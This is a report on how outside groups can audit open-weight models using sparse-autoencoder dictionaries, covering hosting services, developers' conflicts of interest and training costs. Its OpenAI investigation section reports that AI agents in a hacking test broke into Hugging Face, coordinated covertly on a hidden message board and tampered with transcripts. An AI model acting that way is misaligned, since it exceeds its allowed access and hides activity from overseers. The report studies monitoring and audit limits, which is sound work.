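A missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Suppose the university group gives a 50% chance that its model has a distinct representation of flattery. If a dictionary has a recognisable feature for 30% of the concepts that a model represents, finding none for flattery lowers that chance only to 41%. If it has one for 95% of them, the chance falls to about 5%. The group does not know which figure is closer for flattery, so it should report only that it found no feature, not that the model lacks the concept.

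A second dictionary can include features missing from the first, as the wider GPT-2 dictionary did with "make sure". How much it helps depends on how often dictionaries include the missing feature. If every feature had a 30% chance of appearing, a second dictionary would include 30% of those missing from the first. But if a feature appears in at most 5% of runs, even ten more dictionaries would have no more than a 40% chance of including it. A probe or ordinary prompting may then be a better use of the group's time than another dictionary.

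Disagreement between two dictionaries is not enough to show that a supplier deliberately left out or altered a feature. If Karvonen's dictionary for Qwen3-8B has a flattery feature and Alibaba's does not, the difference could come from the random seed rather than from chat training. Paulo and Belrose made two Llama dictionaries using the same method, and 70% of the features in each had no match in the other.

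Training several dictionaries with the supplier's published settings could provide such evidence. If the flattery feature appeared in only a few of them, its absence from the supplier's version would be unremarkable. If it appeared in all of them, the absence would need an explanation, though it could still be an innocent one, such as an unpublished preprocessing choice.

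## What do hosting services such as Neuronpedia add to the dependence?

A group that cannot train its own dictionaries can use an online host to avoid most of the work of running someone else's. The developer decides which dictionaries exist, and the host decides which of them people can use in a browser, how much they can use them, and often which language model writes the labels. Neuronpedia is the main place to search and test features, while Hugging Face stores the files for many dictionaries, including Google's and Alibaba's.

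### What Neuronpedia does

Each feature on Neuronpedia has a dashboard showing the texts that activate it most strongly, how often it is active and which tokens it makes the model more likely to write next. For some dictionaries, users can also type in a new sentence and see whether the feature responds. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the post that introduced the platform to researchers, warns that the strongest examples can mislead and describes live testing as a crucial check. For example, if a feature's top examples all come from thank-you letters, users could test a few new sentences to see whether it responds to gratitude, to flattery or to the format of a letter.

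Neuronpedia offers two ways to search more than 50 million features. One ranks features by how closely their labels match the meaning of the user's query. The other runs a text through the model and lists the features that respond most strongly, so it doesn't depend on labels. Users can also steer a model by turning a feature up or down and see how the answers change.

The site also draws attribution graphs. When *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) announced this function, users could generate graphs on demand only for Gemma 2 2B, using Google's transcoders. Chanin and colleagues added Gemma 3 in January 2026. Programs can use all these functions through an API that opened in March 2024, and anyone can download the underlying data in bulk.

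With a hosting service such as Neuronpedia, the university group looking for flattery in Gemma 3 27B has much less programming to do. The group could search the labels for "compliment", read the dashboards of the best matches, test them on its own sentences and steer the model with one of them, without owning a machine that can run the model.

### Who runs it and who pays for it

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference on the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it used data and code from OpenAI, and that an early version was a game in which players described what neurons responded to. Players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game to focus on tools for researchers.

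Neuronpedia's operator, Decode Research, also maintains SAELens, a software library for training and using SAEs. An outsider who trains their own SAE because they want to depend less on a developer may therefore still use Decode's software.

In October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed its supporters as Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic, Manifund "and others", without amounts. Most of these are grant-makers or funds. Anthropic is the only one that develops language models, and its support could be money, computing power or staff time. Lin's 2025 acknowledgements also include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Decode takes donations through another organisation, Ashgro, on a page called *Decode*. The only donor shown there is David Chanin, who develops SAELens.

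Google DeepMind is not among the named supporters, although Neuronpedia describes its work on Gemma Scope 2 as a collaboration with the company. That collaboration put Google's dictionaries on the site, but it is not evidence that Google paid for the work. Google could still be an unnamed supporter, because the list also includes "and others".

The collaborations influence what visitors see first. Of the nine releases Neuronpedia featured in October, five came from Anthropic or its fellows programme for researchers and two from Google DeepMind. The other two came from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team and from Adam Karvonen and Can Rager.

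### Choices after the developer's

A host can cover much less than the developer released. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope dictionaries cover all 272 layers of its seven models. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced dashboards for about 1% of those layers, one middle layer in each of three models: layer 11 of Qwen3.5-2B, layer 15 of Qwen3.5-9B and layer 31 of Qwen3.5-27B.

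A monitoring group that uses only Neuronpedia would miss much of what Alibaba has published. For Qwen3-8B, for example, the site's June list of new SAEs includes Karvonen's SAE for layer 18 but none of the 72 that Alibaba made for the base version. The group would have to download Alibaba's files and write its own code to use them.

Even the three hosted layers had less functionality than others. According to Neuronpedia's page for *Qwen-Scope* in June 2026, live inference was not enabled and users had to contact the team to request it. Without live inference, the group could read dashboards and search labels on the site but could not test a feature on new sentences or find features by submitting a flattering answer.

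It is unclear whether either limit still applies. The three Qwen-Scope entries in Neuronpedia's June update, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), were the same as in May. The next four posts listed in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* have headlines about other tools. The newest, from 9 November, announces pages for 8.6 million individual neurons and a tool called ICA Lens. *ICA Lens* presents the tool as a way to interpret models "without training another dictionary". Neuronpedia could have added layers or enabled live inference without mentioning it in a headline, so a monitor should check the site before ruling it out.

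Neuronpedia also limits use. In May, it opened an interface for Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. The interface covered one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By default, each user could make 120 explanation requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens, or 1,920 tokens an hour in total. At that rate, the university group would need about 52 hours to get an explanation of every token in 500 answers of 200 tokens each.

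Neuronpedia invites researchers who need higher limits to email. Lin wrote in 2025 that higher limits for its API in general were free, but that Neuronpedia granted them to specific accounts for a set time. In *Introducing* (2026), an August post about a faster engine for running models, Lin said the speed allows higher limits and larger models but gave no new figure for the autoencoders. Neuronpedia expanded its selection slightly in July by adding a small Qwen model that a contributor had trained.

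These choices have ordinary explanations. Neuronpedia was running more than 20 models live in June, which takes expensive hardware, and it polled its users on which models to add next. Lin had written the year before that limited engineering time restricted how many collaborations Neuronpedia could take on. However, a poll of researchers may favour models that are convenient to study over those the public uses most.

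A host can also fill gaps that developers leave. The June update lists 14 recent SAEs, each for one layer of a different model. Three are for Gemma 4 models, for which Google's documentation still listed no dictionaries in August. Decode trained some of the 14 itself, and Modal, a cloud computing company, donated the computing power for two of the Qwen3.5 SAEs. Where Decode trained the SAE, an outside monitor has at least one to use, but depends on Decode's choice of layer instead of the developer's.

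### Who writes the labels

On Neuronpedia, one Gemma 3 27B feature is labelled "the concept of drift". The label was written by gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which, like Gemma, is a Google model. Lin and Chanin also mention a Gemma label that they generated with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A monitor who reads those labels relies on Google for the model under examination, the dictionary and the descriptions of the dictionary's features, even though Neuronpedia chose the model that wrote the descriptions.

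The labelling model receives only a selection of evidence. The dashboard for the "drift" feature draws on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, about 122 million tokens, from two collections of conversations. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear there about 12 times. If those conversations didn't contain a concept, the dashboard would have no examples of it, and the label would describe whatever else activated the feature.

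The labels also depend on the instructions given to the labelling model. Neuronpedia's older method gave the model the tokens that activated a feature and told it to find what they had in common. For one feature in a Gemma transcoder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed "citation numbers", but every token that followed the strongest activations was an "8", so the feature seemed to predict the next token. A newer method, which also gives the model those following tokens, produced "say 8". For another feature, the older method produced a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the newer one identified that the tokens the feature promoted were all cities.

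Lin acknowledged that the newer method may be worse at subtle patterns that span longer texts, because it often uses lists of tokens without their full context, though he had not yet found an example. Flattery could be such a pattern. "Your second stanza is remarkable" may be a fair judgement of one poem and flattery about another, and a list containing "remarkable", "wonderful" and "brilliant" doesn't show which it is.

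Suppose ten features respond to flattery in the group's model. The labelling model describes four as praise, three as exclamation marks and three as addressing the reader. A search for "praise" would find only the first four. The group could find all ten by comparing paired flattering and plain answers, but if the hosting service doesn't offer live inference for that dictionary, the group would have to run the model elsewhere.

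### Checking and replacing a label

The correlation test that Cunningham and colleagues used is one way to score a label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built an open-source pipeline that writes and evaluates labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes the pipeline and introduces five more scoring techniques.

Cost limits how widely anyone can apply such tests. Lin and Chanin note that labelling with a leading model can be expensive and that scoring costs even more. Gemma Scope 2 has more than 64 million features on Neuronpedia, so a monitor should not assume that anyone has tested a given label.

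Neuronpedia has tried natural language autoencoders as a cheaper source of both labels and scores. One method has the autoencoder describe the feature's direction in words, then measures how close that description is in meaning to the existing label. Lin and Chanin say it works "okay". Another method converts the label into an activation and compares it with the feature's direction, but its scores were almost always very bad. Lin and Chanin advise great caution with all of this because they do not know why it sometimes works, and they warn that the autoencoders can make things up. A high score from the first method shows that two automatic descriptions agree, but both could be wrong.

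Users who distrust a label can generate another with the "New Auto-Interp" option on feature pages, and Neuronpedia has published the code for its labelling methods. The site can display several labels for one feature. For example, a GPT-2 feature that responds to "ica" has one label by GPT-3.5 Turbo that mentions the odd fragment "apestica", and another by GPT-4o mini that refers more broadly to scientific, geographical and cultural terms.

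For its ten flattery features, the university group could request new labels from a model made by a company other than Google. It could then test each label by hand on texts that the labelling model had not seen. If a colleague who knows only the label can sort 20 texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't, the label is good enough to use. Checking ten features this way would be quick, but checking all 262,000 in the dictionary would be impossible, so relabelling works best after the paired comparison has produced a shortlist. The group should also record the model and method used for each label, since another user may later find a different description on Neuronpedia.

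### What copying and self-hosting protect

Lin released Neuronpedia's code on 31 March 2025. Decode offers the code and data under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and sell them with few conditions. At the time of the release, the data included more than 60 million features, 50 million labels and 3 billion activation values. It took up over four terabytes then and has since passed five. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, has counted 98 forks of the code, which are copies that other developers control.

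If Neuronpedia closed, a group with a copy of the relevant data would still have the dashboards and labels, and could load them into a version of the site on its own computers. That version would have no rate limits beyond those of the group's hardware, and it could be private. Testing a feature on Neuronpedia's site sends the test prompts to Neuronpedia's servers, which may be a problem for an auditor who wants to keep its tests secret until the audit is over.

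Self-hosting requires more skill than using the site. When Lin released the code, he considered poor documentation and structure the biggest risk to its usefulness. Some later tools make self-hosting easier. The engine Lin announced in August 2026 is open source and includes a calculator that recommends graphics processors for a given model. Lin's team compared the engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other software and found errors in some of the other programs. The choice of software can therefore change a reading even when the model and dictionary are the same, so auditors should repeat important findings with a second program.

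Copying Neuronpedia's exports would not give the group Qwen-Scope dashboards for layers that the site left out, or dictionaries that a developer chose not to train. The group could make the missing dashboards itself from Alibaba's files, but labelling every feature in the Qwen3-8B suite would take about 4.7 million requests to a language model.

Large models also remain expensive to run. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 54 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 3 27B and about 140 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the dictionary and activations need more. Groups without that hardware have to rent it or accept a host's limits, so the groups that most need the free service would find it hardest to replace.

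### Hugging Face and its planned sale to Nvidia

Neuronpedia makes dictionaries easier to use, but many of the underlying files are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Google and Alibaba distribute their suites there, and Decode keeps its Qwen3.5 SAEs there too. If the files became unavailable, anyone who had not saved them could no longer run those dictionaries independently.

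In September 2026 Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji*). Nvidia also develops its own open-weight models, the Nemotron family. If the sale goes through, a competitor of Google and Alibaba will own the company that stores many of the dictionaries for their models.

In its announcement, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform, support open-weight models from every developer and work with other companies' chips and cloud services. It said the site had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to keep the promise, because much of the site's value comes from how many developers use it. But a monitor probably couldn't enforce a general public promise if Nvidia later reduced free storage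 or changed the download terms.

US competition officials are examining the purchase. Two unnamed sources said the Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October. The department had also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, a company whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Some specialists had worried about future access to that software, and Nvidia made a similar promise to keep it open. Such inquiries do not show wrongdoing and may lead to no action.

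The sale had not closed by 4 December 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a strong supporter of open-weight models, had resigned on 12 November, which raised doubts about the plan. Pragya (2026) reported in *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded that his company would keep working for open-source AI. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), Huang returned as chief executive on 1 December, and the companies still expect to close the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it.

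Outside monitors can protect themselves against a change of terms fairly easily by keeping their own copies of the dictionaries, which are small compared with the data needed to train them. At four bytes per number, one of Alibaba's dictionaries for Qwen3-8B takes up about 2 gigabytes, and all 72 take up about 155. Gemma Scope 2, with more than a trillion parameters, would need at least 4 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody can close an open-weight model again after its release, and the same is true of a dictionary once people have copies.

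Google's CC-BY-4.0 terms allow a university or public institute to put a complete mirror of Gemma Scope 2 online. Before mirroring Qwen-Scope, the institution would have to check whether Alibaba's custom licence permits it. Neuronpedia's MIT licence cannot override Alibaba's terms for the weights.

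## What conflict of interest does a developer have, and how could it affect a release?

Keeping a copy of a dictionary protects a monitor against losing it, but not against a bias in how the developer made it. A developer that releases a dictionary is equipping people who may use it to embarrass the company. The worry about this arrangement takes the form of an argument:

1. A developer can lose from an embarrassing finding about its model.
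2. It controls choices that affect what outsiders find.
3. Outsiders cannot easily detect a biased choice.
4. A monitor should therefore not rest a favourable verdict on the developer's dictionary alone.

Someone has a conflict of interest whenever they could gain by doing a job badly, even if they never do. Saying that a developer has one is therefore not an accusation of misconduct.

### What a developer stands to lose

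*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that developers have strong incentives to limit auditors' access unless the law requires more. A thorough audit could expose poor performance, vulnerabilities or careless risk management, which could damage a developer's reputation and possibly make it legally liable. The paper is about access to models, but evidence that a model deceives its users would be just as embarrassing for the developer if someone found it using a released dictionary of the model's features.

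Companies have sometimes acted on such incentives. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, which later became critical to its product plans. It also cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Neither case involved a dictionary, but they show that an employer may block publication even when its research team is willing to publish.

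A developer can also gain from outside scrutiny. Casper and colleagues point out that deeper audits can make a company more credible and help it trace faults to particular parts of a model. Some developers publish faults themselves. In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen team reports that a model it fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B-Base switched to Chinese without being asked in 0.96% of its responses, and that Qwen models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly. But these faults are mild, and the team presents each one with a method for reducing it, so they are weak evidence of how Alibaba would treat a feature for deceiving users.

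The incentive is therefore real but mixed. It is probably strongest for faults that the developer cannot quickly fix or that would make customers doubt its commercial models too.

### What a developer controls

A developer's choices about coverage, training and timing affect what a monitor can find, but the developer doesn't control the rest of the investigation. For example, a university group that looks for flattery in a Gemma model can publish its results without asking Google.

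The group is much freer than the auditors of HireVue, a company that sells automated assessments of job candidates. Raji and colleagues write that HireVue hired a consulting firm to do an audit and controlled the audit's scope. The auditors reviewed the documentation for only one assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue then handled all public communication about the results and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report.

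A licence can give a developer back some of this control. The caution in Alibaba's licence, which makes the project's owner the final judge of what it means, appears in more detail in *Qwen-Scope*. There the Qwen team forbids people to produce and spread harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values", and says that violators bear all legal liability. Suppose a monitor suspects that a Qwen model avoids criticising the Chinese government, turns down the feature that seems responsible, and publishes the model's new answers. Alibaba might accept this as scientific research, but the monitor could not be sure beforehand.

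### Whether outsiders could recognise a biased choice

Dictionaries differ by chance even when their makers are honest, so a missing feature is weak evidence of bias unless honest training would rarely miss it. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer would deliberately leave out a flattery feature, and then finds none in the dictionary. If honest training misses the feature 70% of the time, the monitor's estimate should rise only to about 7%. If honest training misses it 5% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 51%. The monitor can't tell which miss rate applies without other dictionaries for the same model.

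Open weights do prevent a developer from answering a monitor's query with the model's response to a different input, because the monitor runs the model itself. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes made this substitution when answering an auditor. Access to the classifiers' inner layers mattered most for detecting it.

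Outsiders therefore cannot easily detect a biased choice in the dictionary, although they can in the model's outputs or activations. Bias in the dictionary would be easier to detect if the developer published its training text, code and several random seeds, because outsiders could then repeat the work.

### Why the conclusion is limited to favourable verdicts

A monitor needs little trust in the developer to accept an unfavourable finding, because the monitor can check it by prompting the model. The developer also has no obvious motive to plant evidence against its own model.

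A favourable verdict depends on what the monitor did not find. Every dictionary leaves things out, so this would be weak evidence even if an organisation with no stake in the verdict had trained the dictionary. The argument's conclusion would therefore hold even without a conflict of interest.

The conflict makes it harder to estimate how much is missing. A monitor could test a dictionary on 50 concepts that it knows the model represents, such as legal language or French, much as an inspector tests a shop's scales with known weights. If the dictionary has clear features for 45 of them, the monitor might expect a 90% chance of a feature for an unknown fault. But that estimate assumes that embarrassing concepts are no more likely to be missing than harmless ones, and a conflict of interest is a reason to doubt it. (Faults are also likely to be rarer than French, so the estimate would be optimistic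 anyway.)

Evidence from outside the dictionary can support the conclusion that a model lacks a specific fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Harmless replies to a few test prompts would prove little. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if a classifier trained on the model's activations could not predict whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. This still would not be proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

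Such a test can take little compute. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies in the replies of four open-weight models, including a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The probes had between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters. Reading one hidden layer was crucial, while more queries and larger probes helped modestly. Access to more layers did not always help the probes detect kinds of lie that were not in their training data. A monitor could use such a probe to check a developer's claim that its model rarely lies.

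### Four explanations for a gap

When a dictionary lacks something a monitor needs, the developer may have done any of four things. Each needs different evidence.

| Explanation | What the developer did | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Left gaps for lack of time, money or interest | Gaps where the work is expensive or nobody was assigned to it |
| Another purpose | Built the dictionary for its own work | The aims it states and the uses it tests |
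| Selective release | Held back dictionaries or results that would embarrass it | Internal records of what existed and why it stayed private |
| Deliberate alteration | Changed the dictionary to hide something | Training data, code and records that let someone else repeat the training |

Neglect explains many of the known gaps well. Google's second suite filled most of the gaps in its first, including the missing layers of the largest model. A developer trying to conceal something about its large models would have had little reason to do that. But a gap left by neglect can hinder a monitor as much as a deliberate one, because the same information is missing.

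*Qwen-Scope* is the clearest example of a suite built for another purpose. Its subtitle calls the features "development tools". The Qwen team names auditing as an aim in the introduction, alongside controlling and improving models, but leaves to future work the use of features to detect deception, hidden objectives, hallucination and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

The team used the features to improve safety training. It generated examples to activate safety-related features that its existing data rarely activated, then trained a model on 4,000 of these and 4,000 ordinary safety examples. That model handled 77.75% of harmful and harmless test prompts correctly, compared with 71.75% for a model trained on 8,000 ordinary examples. This is useful to a developer that wants its model to refuse the right requests, but an auditor also needs to know whether the model has faults that nobody has thought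 to train against.

Using features in training could make them less useful for monitoring. To stop a model from slipping into Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen team added a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the Chinese-language features were more active than usual on text in other languages. The same method, applied to Chinese, Russian and Korean in five models, cut unwanted switches by more than half in most settings. If a developer did this with a flattery feature, the feature would become less active either because the model flattered people less or because it had come to represent flattery differently. Someone monitoring only that feature could not tell which had happened. In Alibaba's experiments the behaviour itself changed, and nothing in them indicates that the company trained its released chat models this way.

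Casper and colleagues describe how a developer that knows the test cases can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A developer that supplies the dictionary likewise knows which features monitors can watch.

Selective release is much harder to establish from outside. Suppose a developer trains dictionaries for 40 layers and publishes 20. The other 20 might have revealed something embarrassing or just reconstructed the activations badly. The published files look the same in both cases, so only internal messages, experiment logs or testimony from someone who worked there could show why the rest were withheld. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, for AI companies' safety claims, public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

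Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that audited parties can manipulate audit evidence, which suggests that whoever supplies a dictionary could compromise it by altering it.

It is unclear whether any developer has selectively released or deliberately altered a dictionary. The studies of Google's and Alibaba's suites described in earlier sections measured qualities such as reconstruction, consistency and usefulness. They did not look for misconduct, so they are weak evidence that none has occurred. There is also no reason to presume misconduct, since neglect and the suites having been built for other purposes are enough to explain the gaps they found.

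### The case for using the developer's dictionary anyway

The developer is usually the best-equipped organisation to train a dictionary for its model, because it knows what text the model was trained on and has working code and enough computing power for a large suite. Casper and colleagues note that finding good settings for fine-tuning a model can take weeks or months of testing, and that auditors work much faster if they can use the developer's settings. The same is likely true of training dictionaries.

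An independent dictionary that is much worse could therefore reveal less overall than a biased one. Suppose a model has 100 faults. The developer hides the ten worst, and its dictionary reveals 60% of the rest, or 54 faults. An outsider's cheaper dictionary reveals a random 40% of all the faults, including about four of the worst ten. A monitor would learn most by using both. If the developer had hidden nothing, its dictionary would be better for every kind of fault.

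Developers could have kept their dictionaries for their own researchers, and outsiders can notice gaps only because the dictionaries were released. If critics treated every gap as a sign of bad faith, a company could avoid the criticism by releasing nothing, which would leave monitors worse off.

Open weights give the developer a reason to be honest, because anyone can train another dictionary or a probe and contradict it. A company caught altering a dictionary would probably suffer more than it would have from the finding it hid. This deterrent works only if someone is likely to check. It is also weakened because dictionaries vary so much by chance that a dishonest developer would have a plausible excuse for any discrepancy.

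Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from its own dictionaries on harmful prompts. A company trying to oversell its tools would have had good reason to keep those results private, so publishing them is good evidence that the team reports honestly on its tools. It is weaker evidence of how Google would handle a damaging discovery about one of its models, because the results reflected badly on a method rather than on Gemma.

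### Lessons from other kinds of audit

Auditors have long dealt with conflicts like this one. Raji and colleagues distinguish first-party audits, in which a company examines its own products, from third-party audits by ostensibly independent outsiders. They conclude that a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the audited company selects and pays the auditor, decides the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

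Evidence from other industries supports this. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them instead of the firms they inspected. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. However, familiarity also helps auditors understand a firm. A developer examining its own model is the extreme case because it knows the model best and is the least independent.

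By these standards, a university group using Gemma Scope 2 is largely independent, because Google did not select it, does not pay it and does not set its questions. But the group depends on Google for its tools, and the five features by which Raji and colleagues compare audit systems do not include who supplies the tools. The closest feature is access to information. One study they cite found that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed several major violations. Its author partly blamed managers who had screened the information and interviews before the auditors saw them. A developer's dictionary also determines what investigators see, although they can go back to the raw activations, an option with no equivalent for those auditors.

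Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor still relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The researchers recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
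- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The researchers consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now, so on their scale no current audit could rule out that a company had seriously deceived its auditors. A group that has only the published weights and dictionary falls outside the scale, because the levels are for audits with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues call assessments based on public material valuable but insufficient.

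They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and to work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. Their recommendation that auditors should be able to define their own measures, instead of validating an approach the company selected, applies directly to dictionaries. A group that uses only the layers and widths Google recommends comes close to validating Google's approach. Comparing the results with a probe or with ordinary prompting would give the group a measure of its own.

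### The terms of an outside investigation at OpenAI

A company under examination can set the terms even when it cooperates, as happened in a recent investigation of OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. The investigation concerned access to records and models, not dictionaries.

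Under the terms Goyal and colleagues describe, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms each of these points. Two of the researchers came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

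METR's fuller account is in some ways more favourable to OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice to answer questions and provide more complete data. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI said the main model was not available to its own researchers either. METR also states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in its report.

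OpenAI also controlled parts of the investigation and the public report. It asked the researchers to include one of the seven questions, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR had called for a broader inquiry that would have covered causes in training and could have taken weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

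These terms did not prevent embarrassing findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a hidden message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A monitor can therefore learn a lot under conditions set by the company it is examining, but it cannot conclude that there were no problems in the areas those conditions excluded.

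The closest parallel with dictionaries is that the researchers, like a group using Gemma Scope, examined a company's models with a tool from the same company. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the hacking test. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free use of the model for this work. The researchers acknowledged that the tool had missed some of the tampering with transcripts.

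A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the LessWrong forum, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an accident. OpenAI invited the investigators voluntarily. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly.

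METR's researchers say in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Users of a developer's dictionaries are under less pressure because they can publish without the developer's approval. But a group that hopes for early access to the next suite, or just hopes the developer will release one, has a similar reason to be tactful about its findings.

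## Could outsiders train their own dictionaries, separately or together?

A group that trained its own dictionaries would not depend on the developer's goodwill to keep getting them. The cost depends on how much the group wants to cover. Few outside monitors could match Gemma Scope 2, which covers ten models at several sites and widths, with 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion parameters. But a monitor that needs to cover only one model could rent the computing power to train one dictionary per layer for roughly $8,000. Labelling, testing and skilled staff would probably cost more than the computing power.

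### The cost of one modest suite

Suppose a university group wants to train a residual-stream SAE for each of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. Each SAE has 131,072 features and trains on 8 billion tokens, and each activation has 5,376 numbers.

The group has to run Gemma on the text to get the activations. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition:

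$$2 \times (27 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 4.3 \times 10^{20}$$

Each SAE has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix of 5,376 × 131,072 numbers, or about 1.41 billion parameters in total. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to calculate the reconstruction and four to work out how to change the parameters. For all 62 SAEs, that comes to

$$62 \times 6 \times (1.41 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 4.2 \times 10^{21}$$

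This suite would take about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations in total, about 90% of them to train the SAEs. The first Gemma Scope took more than 20% as many operations as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 (roughly 3.1 × 10²³), which is at least 13 times as many as this suite would need.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it sustains 40% of that speed and rents for $2.50 an hour, the group's options look like this:

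| What the group trains | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| One middle layer, 100 million tokens | 2.5 | $6 |
| One middle layer, 8 billion tokens | 200 | $500 |
| All 62 layers at once, 8 billion tokens | 3,200 | $8,000 |
| All 62 layers in turn, rerunning Gemma for each | 12,400 | $31,000 |

The speed, the 40% and the price are all assumptions. If the chips sustained only 20%, every figure would double.

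Training all the layers at once takes the least compute because Gemma processes the text only once, but it needs a lot of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter during training, each SAE needs about 22.5 gigabytes and all 62 need 1.4 terabytes. That would fill 18 H100s, not counting the memory for Gemma itself. With 32 H100s, the job would take about four days.

A group with fewer chips could save the activations instead of rerunning Gemma for each layer. The activations would take up 86 terabytes per layer and 5.3 petabytes in total. At $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $107,000 a month, far more than rerunning the model. Google had a better reason to store activations, because it trained several dictionaries on each set.

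Outsiders often work on a much smaller scale. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* trained an SAE for one layer on about 50 million tokens, which took about four hours on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

The estimate for Gemma leaves out several costs:

- **Failed runs.** While training an SAE for each layer of a very small Qwen model, the maker of *qwen3 0.6b SAE* changed "sae" to "SAE" in the project's name. This restarted the job, and a flaw in the restart left layer 17 well outside the expected range of quality.
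- **Trial settings.** Trying five values of L0 at four layers, on the full text, would add about 940 GPU-hours.
- **Conversations.** A dictionary for the chat model should also train on the model's own replies, which the group would have to generate.
- **Labels.** The suite would have 8.1 million features. At a tenth of a cent each, labelling them would cost as much as the training.
- **Staff.** Several months of a specialist's time would cost more than the computing.

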